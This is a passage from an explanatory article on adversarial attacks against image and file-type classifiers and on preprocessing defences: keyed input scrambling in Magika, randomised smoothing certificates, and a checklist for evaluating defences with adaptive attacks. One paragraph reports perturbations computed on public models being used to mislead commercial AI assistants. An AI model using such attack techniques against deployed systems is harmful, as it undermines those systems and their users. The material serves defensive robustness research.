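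There were too few plausible positions to keep the secret for long, so Nasr and colleagues used a much larger set of transformations. They split the input into 16-byte blocks, scrambled each block with one round of AES (a standard encryption method) under a secret key, and trained the network on the scrambled bytes. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

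Scrambling the input with a key works in almost the opposite way to binarisation. A threshold removes small changes even if the attacker knows where it is. Scrambling keeps those changes, but an attacker without the key can't predict what the network will receive. Extra rounds of AES scrambled the input more but sharply reduced the network's accuracy. Magika may also be an easy case because different file types have such different patterns, and Nasr and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on harder tasks.

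The keyed defence for Magika was meant to make Magika no longer the easiest part of the system to attack. That is a sensible goal for a company, but a much weaker claim than robustness. Its designers don't claim to have solved the underlying problem, and an attacker with both the key and the weights, or with enough queries, could still succeed. The defence also fits Kerckhoffs' principle fairly well, because the method is public and only the key is secret, although replacing the key presumably means retraining the network.

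Secrecy alone is less reliable. Gu and colleagues included an attacker who could see only whether an image went to the cloud. With no preprocessing in place, trying at most 30 random perturbations per image raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 88.5%. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on several public image models and used them to mislead commercial assistants without knowing the assistants' internals. Transfer from a single model is often poor, though attackers who can train or download many substitutes do much better. Between the two screenshot models that Ran and Zhao attacked, transfer succeeded in only 17% of cases in one direction and 39% in the other.

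### Proofs instead of attacks

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on whether the attacker tried hard enough. Thresholding has such proofs, but they cover only inputs whose values mostly lie far from the thresholds. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, works for any kind of image. The certified purifiers combine it with a denoiser, but it doesn't need one.

The proof doesn't depend on the base classifier. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning class, and an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The shift does the most damage when the boundary between the classes is flat and lies directly across its path. In that case the winning share falls from p to

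Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With any other boundary it falls by no more than this. The answer can't change while the share is above one half, which is where the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) comes from. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, an attack of length 0.3 can reduce the share to 87% at worst.

Random resizing and stochastic pruning also relied on randomness, but they depended on attackers being unable to average over it. Here the defender does the averaging, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the noise except the particular draws. As with the certified purifiers, the guarantee requires heavy computation and covers only a small radius.

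*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, reports that attackers have also targeted certified defences, citing the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues. A correct proof holds for every perturbation within its budget, so such an attack has to exceed that budget, for example with a change that is large in the chosen norm but hard to see. A certificate also doesn't show whether the budget includes the changes a real attacker would make.

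### What a sound test includes

A good test of a preprocessing defence starts with a claim that someone else could refute. The claim should specify the accuracy, the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows and how many queries they can make. The designer should also publish the code and the trained network. In 2018, only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied had complete code available.

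The attack itself then needs several checks:

1. Run it on the base classifier without the defence. If it fails there, its failure on the defended system means nothing. The adaptive attack on dithering failed this check, since it left an undefended network with more than 90% accuracy.
2. Attack the whole system, with the real transformation in the forward direction and more than one substitute for the gradient. Watch whether the loss rises during the search. In the codec study, the loss moved much less under BPDA than under the attack with the weighted average, which showed that BPDA was searching poorly.
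3. For a random defence, increase the number of draws per step until more draws stop helping. Report how often the system errs on repeated tries as well as on one.
4. Add attacks that need no gradient, and inputs that the transformation leaves unchanged. For a binariser, this means flipping whole pixels as well as adding grey noise.
5. Count an input as robust only if it withstands every attack.
6. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the search is stuck.

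The designer should compare the defended classifier with the same classifier without preprocessing and with an adversarially trained classifier of similar size. Thermometer encoding looked like progress until someone compared it with adversarial training alone under the same attack. The designer should also report each classifier's accuracy on clean inputs, since a filter that protects a system by discarding useful detail may not be worth having. If the transformation is simple enough, as with a single threshold on MNIST, certificates or an exact calculation can also give a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

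If the designer changes the defence after a successful attack, the old attack is no longer adaptive and the designer needs a new one. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which gives a reliable score only if the designer hasn't tuned the system to it.
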